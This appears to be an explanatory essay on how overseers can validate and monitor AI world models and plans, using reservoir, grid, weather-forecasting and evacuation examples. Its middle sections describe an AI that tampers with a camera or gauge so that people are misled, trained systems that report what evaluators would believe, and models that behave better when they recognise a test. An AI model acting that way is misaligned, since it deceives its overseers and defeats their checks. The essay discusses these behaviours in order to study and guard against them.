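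A small experiment can answer questions that records can't, as with the coin-toss trial at the other reservoir. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) constructs a set of simple environments with two actions. Any method that learns only from records must do badly in at least one of them, but a single informative trial of an action is enough to find the best choice in any of them.

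### Plans that go beyond the data

Huang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (August 2026) that some assumption is unavoidable when a fixed plan enters conditions that nobody has observed. No safety guarantee can hold in every world that fits the data, give a finite range of outcomes, and also assume nothing about the model's error beyond the data.

The method assumes a limit on how quickly the model's error can change. Suppose a reservoir model's prediction was 1 percentage point too low in a 50 mm storm, and the overseer assumes the error changes by at most 0.1 points for each extra millimetre of rain. In a 100 mm storm, the prediction could then be up to 6 points too low. A plan with a predicted peak of 93% would pass, because the true peak could be at most 99%. If the error could change twice as fast, the true peak might reach 104% and the plan would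 fail.

Data can disprove the assumed limit on how quickly the model's error changes, but can never confirm it. Storms of 40 mm and 50 mm with errors 3 points apart would disprove it, but no number of small storms can rule out a sudden jump in error at 80 mm, when the ground becomes saturated. In one simulation, the true rate of change was about 32 times the assumed one. The available data didn't contradict the assumption, and the method approved a plan that hit an obstacle.

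The team also tested the method on short plans from a learned controller. The method declined to approve 5% of the plans closest to the data and 96% of those farthest away. More data helped only if it came from the right conditions. In a simulated vehicle test, a simpler method set one error limit from all the observations. For plans outside the observed region, its predicted range contained the vehicle's true path 42% of the time with 25 observations, but less than 5% of the time with 400. The extra observations all came from familiar conditions, so they narrowed the range without making it more accurate.

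### What remains for a one-off strategic plan

Most of these assumptions may hold for a warehouse robot. It has a known set of actions, its operators can try them at random, and its decisions are similar from day to day. A government deciding whether to let an AI reorganise its electricity grid can rely on very few of them.

Calibration fails for a national grid because a 5% limit would take at least 19 comparable reorganisations with known results for both the new grid and the old one. Hidden confounding is also likely, because the reasons countries reorganise their grids, such as wealth or a history of blackouts, also affect the results. Nobody can put the grid into every state and try every action. The plan's length is another obstacle. With 60 monthly decisions and a model error of 0.01 at each step, the predicted advantage would have to be about half of the highest possible total, even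 with the tighter bound.

The assumption that the possible actions are known partly holds. The government can write down the AI's plan and the reference plan and compare them, but this doesn't rule out a better third plan.

The inequality also still holds, because it's just arithmetic. But the limit on the error must now come from engineering knowledge and explicit assumptions. Suppose the AI predicts that the new grid will save $2 billion a year, mostly because households will move their electricity use to cheaper hours. Engineers might calculate that the saving disappears if fewer than 40% of households do so. The overseer can then make approval explicitly conditional on more than 40% doing so, and look for evidence against that assumption, for example in the results of earlier pricing trials.

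## Checking a model that knows more than its overseers

People can investigate whether 40% of households will change the times when they use electricity, but some of an AI's predictions may be much harder to judge. Suppose the AI finds a pattern in readings from thousands of substations and predicts that the new grid has a 2% chance of a national blackout within ten years. No engineer can follow the calculation, and the government has to decide this year. The overseer can still check whether the AI's predictions are consistent with each other.

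### Consistency checks

A consistency check compares forecasts that are logically related. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes several. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, two wordings of a question should get the same answer, and the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres can't get slower over time. Similarly, a blackout within ten years must be at least as likely as one within five.

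The law of total probability gives a stricter check. The ground above the reservoir is either frozen or not, so

P(overflow) = P(frozen) × P(overflow if frozen) + P(not frozen) × P(overflow if not frozen).

Suppose the AI forecasts a 2% risk of overflow after holding the water. In separate conversations, it gives a 30% chance that the ground is frozen, a 9% risk of overflow if it is, and a 1% risk if it isn't. Those answers imply a risk of 0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.4%. The direct forecast is below the 3.1% limit in the decision record and the implied one is above it, so the overseer learns before the storm arrives that the AI's answers support opposite decisions.

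Another way to measure inconsistency is to treat a model's probabilities as betting odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to test 15 models on forecasts of daily share returns. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range, 38.3% for the range next to it, and 81.7% for the two combined, although the two parts add up to 78.3%. Anyone who bet on each part and against the whole would make a guaranteed profit of 1.1 cents per dollar of stakes.

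The researchers asked each model 14 related questions about a share's next-day return, each in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. When the researchers asked it all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. An overseer should therefore ask related questions separately, because a model that gets them together can make its answers consistent without making them more accurate.

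These checks work at any distance into the future and don't require waiting for the outcome. For single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.7% and 0.8%.

The best current models give fairly consistent probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on using records to infer a hidden fact, such as which fault a machine had. It compared each model's direct answers with the answers implied by its other probabilities under the law of total probability. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The true probabilities were all between 10% and 90%, so these figures may not hold for rare disasters.

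Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so an overseer can use the gap to flag doubtful forecasts, but not to decide which answer to trust. On the most inconsistent questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were further from the truth on average than its implied answers, while the reverse was true for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers should shrink it. Much of Gemini's gap persisted across the wordings.

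### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Suppose the AI's model leaves out the effect of frozen ground. It gives a 1% risk of overflow on frozen nights, 1% on other nights and 1% overall. These forecasts are consistent, even if the true risk on frozen nights is 9%. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody could make a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss whatever happens) against that forecaster.

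Some checks are also easy to pass. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of them. They compared ten checks with the accuracy of language models from 2024. Violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) correlated with the models' Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship arises because better models do better at both tasks.

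The team then adjusted one model's forecasts to make them consistent. The forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. A developer who trains a model to pass consistency checks may therefore make those checks less informative, much as tuning on test data spoils a test. The overseer should keep some checks that the developer hasn't used in training.

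### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI's answers may also be consistent because they all describe what people would believe, which may differ from what its world model predicts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Tampering with the camera can produce a good video. The AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations to predict that video correctly, but people who watch the video won't see the tampering.

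The reservoir could have the same problem. Suppose the planner finds a gate setting that creates a current past the gauge, so that the gauge reads 95% while water pours over the far end of the dam. The world model predicts the gauge reading perfectly, so comparing its predictions with the gauge would not reveal the overflow.

One remedy is to train the AI to answer the question "Will the reservoir overflow?" in cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the world model's prediction into words, and would answer yes in the misleading gauge case. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the gauge, and would answer no. In the training cases the person's conclusion is correct, so both systems give the same answers and get the same score. If people label some cases wrongly, the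 human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

The AI may also describe the world in unfamiliar terms. Its model might have no single variable for an overflow, only the speed and pressure of water at a million points. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formalises the argument by proving that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof assumes that the evaluators would make mistakes in some conditions outside the training data, and that training has no preference among systems that perform optimally on that data. A system that predicts the evaluators' verdict performs optimally, so training may produce it. If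 the training feedback contains mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is dishonest.

The theorem doesn't show how likely a dishonest system is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the network's internal states.

### The main lines of attack

One approach is to train an AI to answer easy questions honestly and hope that it also answers hard ones honestly. Another is to search the network's internal activity, without using labels, for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. But other features also do this, such as whether a character in the text would agree with the statement.

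*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches under more realistic conditions and found no reliable method. When the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

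They also tested whether the methods could detect malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones. Even the best method, training on easy questions, ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with a large model and 67% with a small one. The models dated from 2024, so current ones may do better. The team warns that in real use there would be no correct answers to compare with, and a method could fail unnoticed until it caused a disaster.

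Other researchers train a second network to read a model's internal states. An activation oracle is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about such states in ordinary language. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. The tests used models trained to rely on a secret word without disclosing it.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have one copy of a model describe an internal state in words and another try to reconstruct the state from the description. They score the description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original state. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* page explains that this indirect score is necessary because nobody can check directly whether a description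 is accurate. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries the information needed to reconstruct the state, but people could still misread the text.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it which quality applies. When developers use the model, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. Since no ideal evaluator took part in training, this relies on the model extrapolating correctly.

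For now, these methods are more useful for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. If an oracle's answer suggests that the gauge will mislead people, engineers can inspect the gauge, but the overseer learns much less from an answer that raises no alarm.

### When an AI can recognise a test

Most of the tests in earlier sections rely on an AI behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Models can sometimes tell the two apart, for example from details that appear only in test environments. If an AI forecasts carefully when it recognises a test and carelessly otherwise, 3,000 successful tests put no upper bound on its failure rate in use. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since training may have rewarded different behaviour in situations that look like tests.

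An AI may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to study this. The researchers gave an activation oracle the model's internal states and asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They tried the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. Any blind spots in the oracle would also limit this method.

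An overseer can reduce the problem by scoring a random sample of the forecasts the AI made during ordinary work, chosen after it made them. This suits decisions that come up often. A plan to reorganise a national grid may be unlike anything in the AI's ordinary work, so a good record on that work might not show how the AI behaves when it knows the stakes are real.

### Requiring a model that people can inspect

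The alternative is to stop relying on the AI's hidden model and require an explicit one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of such approaches with three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
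- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI or its plan meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI proposes a schedule that releases enough water to lower the reservoir by 3 percentage points before the storm. In the world model, the reservoir is 90% full and the storm will add at most 12 points. The specification requires the level to stay below 100%. The verifier proves that the peak is at most 90 − 3 + 12 = 99%. The proof holds regardless of how the AI chose the schedule, so nobody has to know whether the AI is honest or has recognised a test. The specification refers to the water itself, so a plan that only keeps the gauge reading low doesn't satisfy it.

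But if the ground is frozen and the storm adds 14 points, the water reaches 101% and the reservoir overflows. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the plan is safe only in worlds that fit the model, and this world doesn't fit it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
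| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited, perhaps written with AI help |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

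Most of the learned world models in earlier sections are at Level 1. One system can mix levels, for example by using a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it. The guarantees vary too, from ordinary testing to a proof short enough for people to read. In 2024, formal verification took a lot of expert work even for fairly simple software. AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the world model is now likely to be the harder part.

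An overseer can include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but only 49% for 30 days. The guarantee stays within the reservoir's 3.1% limit for 31 hours. Someone still has to justify the value of ε by some means other than a proof.

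Safety engineers have long had this problem. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that stating the assumptions about a system's environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the work. They also show how understanding a system can justify more confidence in it. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n hours without one. If engineers already have strong reasons to think that the system contains no dangerous faults, the same record can support confidence in about 10n more hours. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can have such reasons for learned components, because nobody understands those components well enough.

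### Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safety proposal, has also proposed Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions without pursuing goals. His organisation, LawZero, is developing it. As Potash describes the system, its Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is given all the evidence, and its Explainer proposes hidden causes, such as frozen ground. The system can answer a question directly or by averaging over the proposed causes. Its training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so the two methods should give the same answer.

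Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's approach at Level 2, or at Level 4 if its models pass further checks. More computation should bring its probabilities closer to the correct ones. But Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems without goals, including Scientist AI. Removing a system's goals therefore doesn't guarantee honest answers to questions that people can't check.

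The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the explicit approach. The plan was for AI to help experts write world models and specifications, and for a gatekeeper to allow another AI's actions only with a guarantee that they met the specification.

### Can anyone write down enough of the world?

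Critics of guaranteed safety doubt that anyone can write an accurate model of something as complicated as an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model needs only enough detail for the claim being proved. Engineers could prove, without modelling the rest of the world, that a DNA synthesiser will never make certain pathogens. A model can also allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do, as long as the plan is shown to be safe across the whole range. For the grid, engineers could try to prove that the power stays on however many households change their habits. That guarantee would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the plan saves $2 billion a year.

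They also reply, less convincingly, that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model may exist only inside a network nobody can read, and they acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice accuracy or clarity. A narrow model that people can read may add little to the checks engineers already make, while a broad one may have to be about as capable as the AI itself. The most promising uses are probably in between, such as a model of the human body detailed enough to show whether a new drug is toxic.

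A gap between the model and the world will remain, and conservative bounds can cover some of it. If the reservoir model allows for a storm that adds up to 16 points, the proof covers the earlier example of frozen ground, but the schedule must release more than 6 points instead of 3. Widening the margin wastes more water, and the plan may be no better than the standing rule if the margin is wide enough.

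People still have to validate the explicit model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down lets regulators and the public challenge them. Engineers can compare a claim like "the storm will add at most 12 points" with past storms, even if they can't follow how the AI chose its schedule. They can also watch the water during the storm and switch to a simple backup plan if it rises faster than the model allows. But written assumptions can still be false, and experts who all overlook frozen ground will approve a model that omits it.

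## Acting on a partly validated model and watching for failure

With a storm six hours away, an overseer may have run every available test and still not know whether the ground above the reservoir is frozen. If the overseer waits, the operators will follow their standing rule, which also rests on untested assumptions. The overseer can instead look for a plan that works acceptably under several models, carry it out in reversible steps, and watch for signs that the model is wrong.

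### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, is meant for decisions in which people can't agree on the probabilities or on which model is right. It starts with the plans, whereas analysts usually settle on the probabilities first and then pick the plan with the best expected result. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a process in which analysts propose a plan, identify groups of futures in which it fails, and weigh the tradeoffs of protecting it against those failures. The failures may suggest a better plan, and RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes repeating the cycle until the decision-makers settle on one.

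Scenario discovery is a search for the conditions under which a plan fails. Analysts run each plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, and an algorithm looks for a short description that separates the failures from the successes. For the reservoir, that description might be "holding the water fails when the ground is frozen and the storm brings more than 50 mm". Lempert gives the example of a regional transport plan with mobility, equity and climate goals for 2035. The conditions that best separated success from failure included cars' fuel efficiency and how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth. Watching a few conditions like these is much easier than checking a whole model.

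In an early study, Lempert's team used 1,611 versions of an economic model to compare a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with subsidies for low-emission technology. Every version reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, yet their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so the team couldn't use past data to tell which version to trust. The combination did better except when new technology would spread easily and climate damage would be small, and even then it did only a little worse, relatively, than the tax alone. The team then ran a computer search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

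### Three plans under three models

The reservoir's operators could also release half as much water as the standing rule requires, at a cost of $15,000. Suppose the overseer has three models that fit the records about equally well: the AI's model, one that assumes wet soil and one that assumes frozen ground. The table gives each plan's expected cost under each model and, in brackets, its regret, which is how much that cost exceeds the best plan's under the same model.

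| Plan | AI's model | Wet-soil model | Frozen-ground model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | $20,000 (0) | $40,000 ($10,000) | $90,000 ($55,000) | $55,000 |
| Release half | $23,000 ($3,000) | $30,000 (0) | $43,000 ($8,000) | $8,000 |
| Release fully | $31,000 ($11,000) | $32,000 ($2,000) | $35,000 (0) | $11,000 |

Releasing half has the smallest largest regret. It is never more than $8,000 worse than the best plan, whichever model is right.

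Maximising expected value can give a different answer. If the overseer gives the three models probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, holding costs about $21,500 on average and releasing half costs about $23,500, so the operators should hold. Releasing half becomes cheaper once the frozen-ground model's probability passes about 5%. Expected value gives the lowest total cost over many storms, so an overseer who can defend the 1% figure should use it, but one who can't tell 1% from 10% has a good reason to release half.

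Releasing half is the robust choice, but if the AI's model is right, it wastes $3,000 per storm, or $300,000 over 100 storms. The overseer could avoid most of that cost by measuring the ground temperature, and the table shows why the measurement would be worth making.

The choice also depends on which models the overseer includes. Suppose the overseer adds a fourth model, in which the storm is far heavier than forecast and the three plans cost $300,000, $135,000 and $40,000. The maximum regret of releasing half now is then $95,000, and releasing fully becomes the better choice. The rule gives the fourth model as much influence as the others, however unlikely it is, so anyone could force a cautious answer by adding extreme models.

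A milder rule is to count the models under which a plan's regret stays within a limit. With a limit of $10,000, releasing half and releasing fully are each acceptable under three of the four models. This rule reduces the influence of one extreme model, but near-copies of a model would each count separately. As with the independent simulator, the overseer should keep one model out of the planner's search and use it to check the chosen plan.

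### Reversible steps and a fallback agreed in advance

An adaptive plan changes as people learn more. RAND devised assumption-based planning, a method for writing such plans, to help the US Army adjust after the Cold War. Planners first identify the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would make the plan fail. They then look for actions that make those assumptions more likely to hold, actions that limit the damage if they fail, and signposts, which are observable events that show whether an assumption is failing.

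The AI's plan for the electricity grid assumed that at least 40% of households would move their electricity use to cheaper hours. The government could make this more likely by giving households timers for their water heaters, and could keep two old power stations ready in case the assumption fails. The signpost could be the share of households in a trial district whose meters show, after six months, that they have moved their use. If the share is below 40%, the district returns to the old prices.

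It is best to agree on that response before the trial starts, because people who have staked money and reputation on a plan are tempted to explain away bad results. Lempert's team wrote such rules into their climate policies. A subsidy would end permanently once the technology's market share passed one threshold, or if the share was still below another threshold after a set number of years.

A trial can be worth the delay. Suppose the assumption has a 70% chance of holding, and the whole reorganisation would gain $10 billion if it holds and lose $20 billion if it doesn't. Acting everywhere at once would gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1 billion on average. Starting with a trial in a tenth of the country would reduce the gain to $9 billion because of the delay, but would limit the loss to $2 billion if the trial revealed the problem. The average gain would then be 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 2 = $5.7 billion,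 or $3 billion if the trial had a 50% chance of missing the problem.

Some steps only look reversible. If the staff of the old power stations have found other jobs by the time the trial ends, the stations can no longer serve as a fallback. The overseer should therefore also test the fallback during the trial.

Success at each stage can also justify the next one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation during a system's first year, because few copies are in use. They could then use that year's record to support confidence in the second. Learned components probably lack the prior assurance this approach relies on, so their stages have to be much smaller.

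### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Once a plan is under way, people can compare each prediction with what happens to detect drift, a lasting change in the model's errors. A run of small errors in the same direction may be more serious than a single large error, which may be bad luck.

A standard way to detect such a run is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose the reservoir model's errors in peak water level normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. After each storm, an engineer takes the observed peak minus the predicted peak, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

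new total = max(0, old total + error − 0.5).

Suppose six storms have errors of 0.3, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9, 2.1 and 1.7 points. If we subtract 0.5 from each error and never let the running total fall below zero, the total goes 0, 1.1, 1.8, 2.2, 3.8, 5.0. It passes a threshold of 4 at the sixth storm, although no single error is unusually large. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. The average times to a false alarm and to detection assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

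| Threshold | Storms between false alarms | Storms needed to detect a 1-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 39 | about 4 |
| 4 | about 340 | about 8 |
| 6 | about 2,600 | about 12 |

The overseer can use two thresholds. When the total passes 2, a person has to check every plan before the operators act on it. When it passes 4, the operators return to the standing rule. To restore trust after that, someone should find out why the total rose and test the repaired model on new outcomes, rather than just reset the total to zero after a few good storms.

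Wang and colleagues point out that a mismatch can come from a late sensor reading, an outside disturbance or an action that wasn't carried out as proposed, as well as from an error in the model. An action that wasn't carried out as proposed can make the next version of the model worse. Suppose the AI proposes holding the water, but the operators overrule it and release some, and the level falls. If the record lists only the AI's proposal, a model trained on it may learn that holding the water makes the level fall. The record therefore needs both the proposed action and the actual one.

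The fallback also has to work when the AI's model is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a safety check is useless if it relies on the same faulty model of the world as the system it checks. They give the better example of a drone that has to stay within a permitted area, where an ordinary navigation system can track its position and take over if the drone leaves. Nuclear power stations typically have three layers: a control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a separate, thoroughly tested system that shuts it down. The second layer makes disruptive shutdowns rarer, but the third provides the guarantee of safety.

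### When the effects arrive late

Monitoring works much less well when an action takes a long time to have an effect. With a threshold of 4, the CUSUM needs about eight outcomes to detect a 1-point bias. If a government makes one decision a month and sees each result two years later, it will have made about 32 decisions by the time the alarm sounds. A lower threshold would reduce that number by only a few, because most of the wait comes from the two-year delay.

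People can watch intermediate results instead, such as how many households have bought timers. But these test only the early part of the causal chain, because households might buy timers and never switch them on.

An alarm can also be correct but come too late. Suppose the reservoir is rising by 1.5 points an hour and the gates take two hours to open. The water will rise another 3 points after the operators act, so they have to act before the level reaches 97%, and an alarm at 98% can't prevent an overflow. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers detected unexpected forces on a real quadcopter by comparing its motion with a world model's predictions. The experiment showed that such an alarm can detect a problem, but not that it would do so early enough to save the aircraft. The overseer should work out the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed, then set the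 alarm threshold to leave enough time to act before then.

### How a weather centre adopted AI forecasting

The European weather centre ECMWF, for example, adopted its AI system, AIFS, in stages. It released an early version in October 2023 and scored it publicly against its physics-based system from the start (ECMWF, 2023). *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a test phase of about 16 months in which AIFS ran four times a day. In February 2025, ECMWF put AIFS into full service alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025).

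An ensemble of 51 AI forecasts followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares it with the physics-based ensemble over a year of forecasts, up to 15 days ahead. The AI ensemble was up to 25% better on some measures, but worse on wind speed near the ground and on conditions high in the atmosphere. In April 2025, when Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to parts of the southern Alps, both ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event. Both predicted too little rain, and the AI ensemble seemed to underestimate it more. Two weeks later, the AI ensemble predicted a French heatwave more accurately. A forecaster with both systems could learn from such comparisons where each was weak, which a single overall score would have hidden.

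Even so, a fault reached users of ECMWF's AI forecasting model, AIFS Single. ECMWF's public list *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes how the model predicted rain day after day under clear skies at certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. Training had put too much weight on soil moisture, and the model had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. The developers cut that weight by a factor of 100, and ECMWF (2025) released the corrected version on 31 July.

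The corrected model had about the same average skill as the faulty one, so average scores would hardly have revealed the problem. The long test phase was also of limited help. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, lists soil moisture among the variables new in that version, so runs of earlier versions couldn't have shown the fault.

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed it. AIFS starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. ECMWF upgraded that system in May 2026, and Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the new estimates made the existing AI models less accurate. They retrained the models with five months of data from the upgraded system, and the retrained models did better than the old ones when both started from the new estimates. But some errors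 in Arctic temperatures near the ground were still 30% larger than before the upgrade when the team scored forecasts against ECMWF's own estimates of the weather. The decline was less evident when they scored forecasts against direct observations.

Before the switch on 12 May, ECMWF ran the new version of its physics-based system in parallel with the old one for almost three months, but did the same for its AI system for only four weeks, which is just part of one season. An overseer should repeat the old tests after any change to the model, its sensors or the software that supplies its data. Those tests should include rare conditions because, as Wang and colleagues warn, an update can improve a model's performance on recent conditions while removing an ability.

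The physics-based system still runs as a check, and ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare the two. The check isn't fully independent, because both systems start from the same estimate and an error in it affects both. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that would remove this shared dependence by forecasting directly from observations. The prototype has to handle gaps and delays in live data that weren't present in the developers' carefully prepared historical data.

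The centre has also adjusted its tests for slower outcomes. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, which are running experimentally. Much of the skill at that range comes from events that occur only a few times a year, so one year of testing would not be enough to judge the forecasts. The developers therefore kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing.

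An AI that makes plans is harder to introduce this way. ECMWF can issue two forecasts for the same day and score both because neither changes the weather, but a government can carry out only one plan at a time. It could keep following the reference plan for a year while the AI makes its own plans, and score the AI's predictions about the reference plan. This would catch many errors, but it wouldn't test the AI's predictions about its own plans.

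### The validation record

The overseer needs a written record of what people tested, what they found and when approval ends. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a July 2026 post prompted by the Stanford HAI brief, proposes questions that such a record should answer. What must the model represent for the intended use, what real-world evidence shows that it does, and where does it stop being reliable? Has anyone independently tested how well it transfers to the real world? What happens at the limits of its competence? Who approved the evidence, and who can stop the system? The post also calls for a time-stamped log that links what the system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took, along with software versions and human interventions.

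The following entry is invented. In 36 hours, a hurricane will flood the roads out of a coastal county of 120,000 people. The standing plan is to order everyone to leave at once, but an AI proposes sending them in three waves.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Three waves, eight hours apart (predicted to take 26 hours), or everyone at once (34 hours) |
| What the model must represent | Road capacity, how many people leave before their turn, and how many have no car |
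| Real-world evidence | Three past evacuations. Predicted times were wrong by up to 5 hours for the AI's model and 2 hours for the county's usual estimate. None used waves |
| Limits of reliability | More than 30% of the later waves leaving early, or a closed bridge |
| Independent test | A university's separate traffic model predicts 29 hours for the waves |
| Signpost | Cars on the main road by hour 4: 9,000 predicted, 7,500 to 10,500 acceptable. Second count at hour 8 |
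| Fallback | Open every lane to outbound traffic and tell everyone who remains to leave. Takes 23 hours, plus 2 for error, so the order must go out by hour 11 |
| Approval and authority to stop | The county's emergency director approved the evidence. The duty officer can stop the plan alone |
| Log | Versions of the model and road data; every prediction, proposed order and actual order, with times |
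| End of approval | After this storm, or at any change to the model, sensors or roads |

The predicted saving of 8 hours exceeds the combined error of 7, so the plan narrowly passes the acceptance test. The error figures come from evacuations without waves, so they are weaker evidence for this plan. The case for the plan is that the standing one could take the full 36 hours, leaving no margin, while evacuating in waves should take at most 31 if past errors are a fair guide.

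The duty officer should recalculate the fallback deadline with each new weather forecast. If the hurricane speeds up and the roads are expected to flood five hours sooner, the order has to go out by hour 6, before the second count. Afterwards, the county should add the actual traffic counts and evacuation time to the record. Those figures can be used to test the model even if the storm turns away and the roads never flood.
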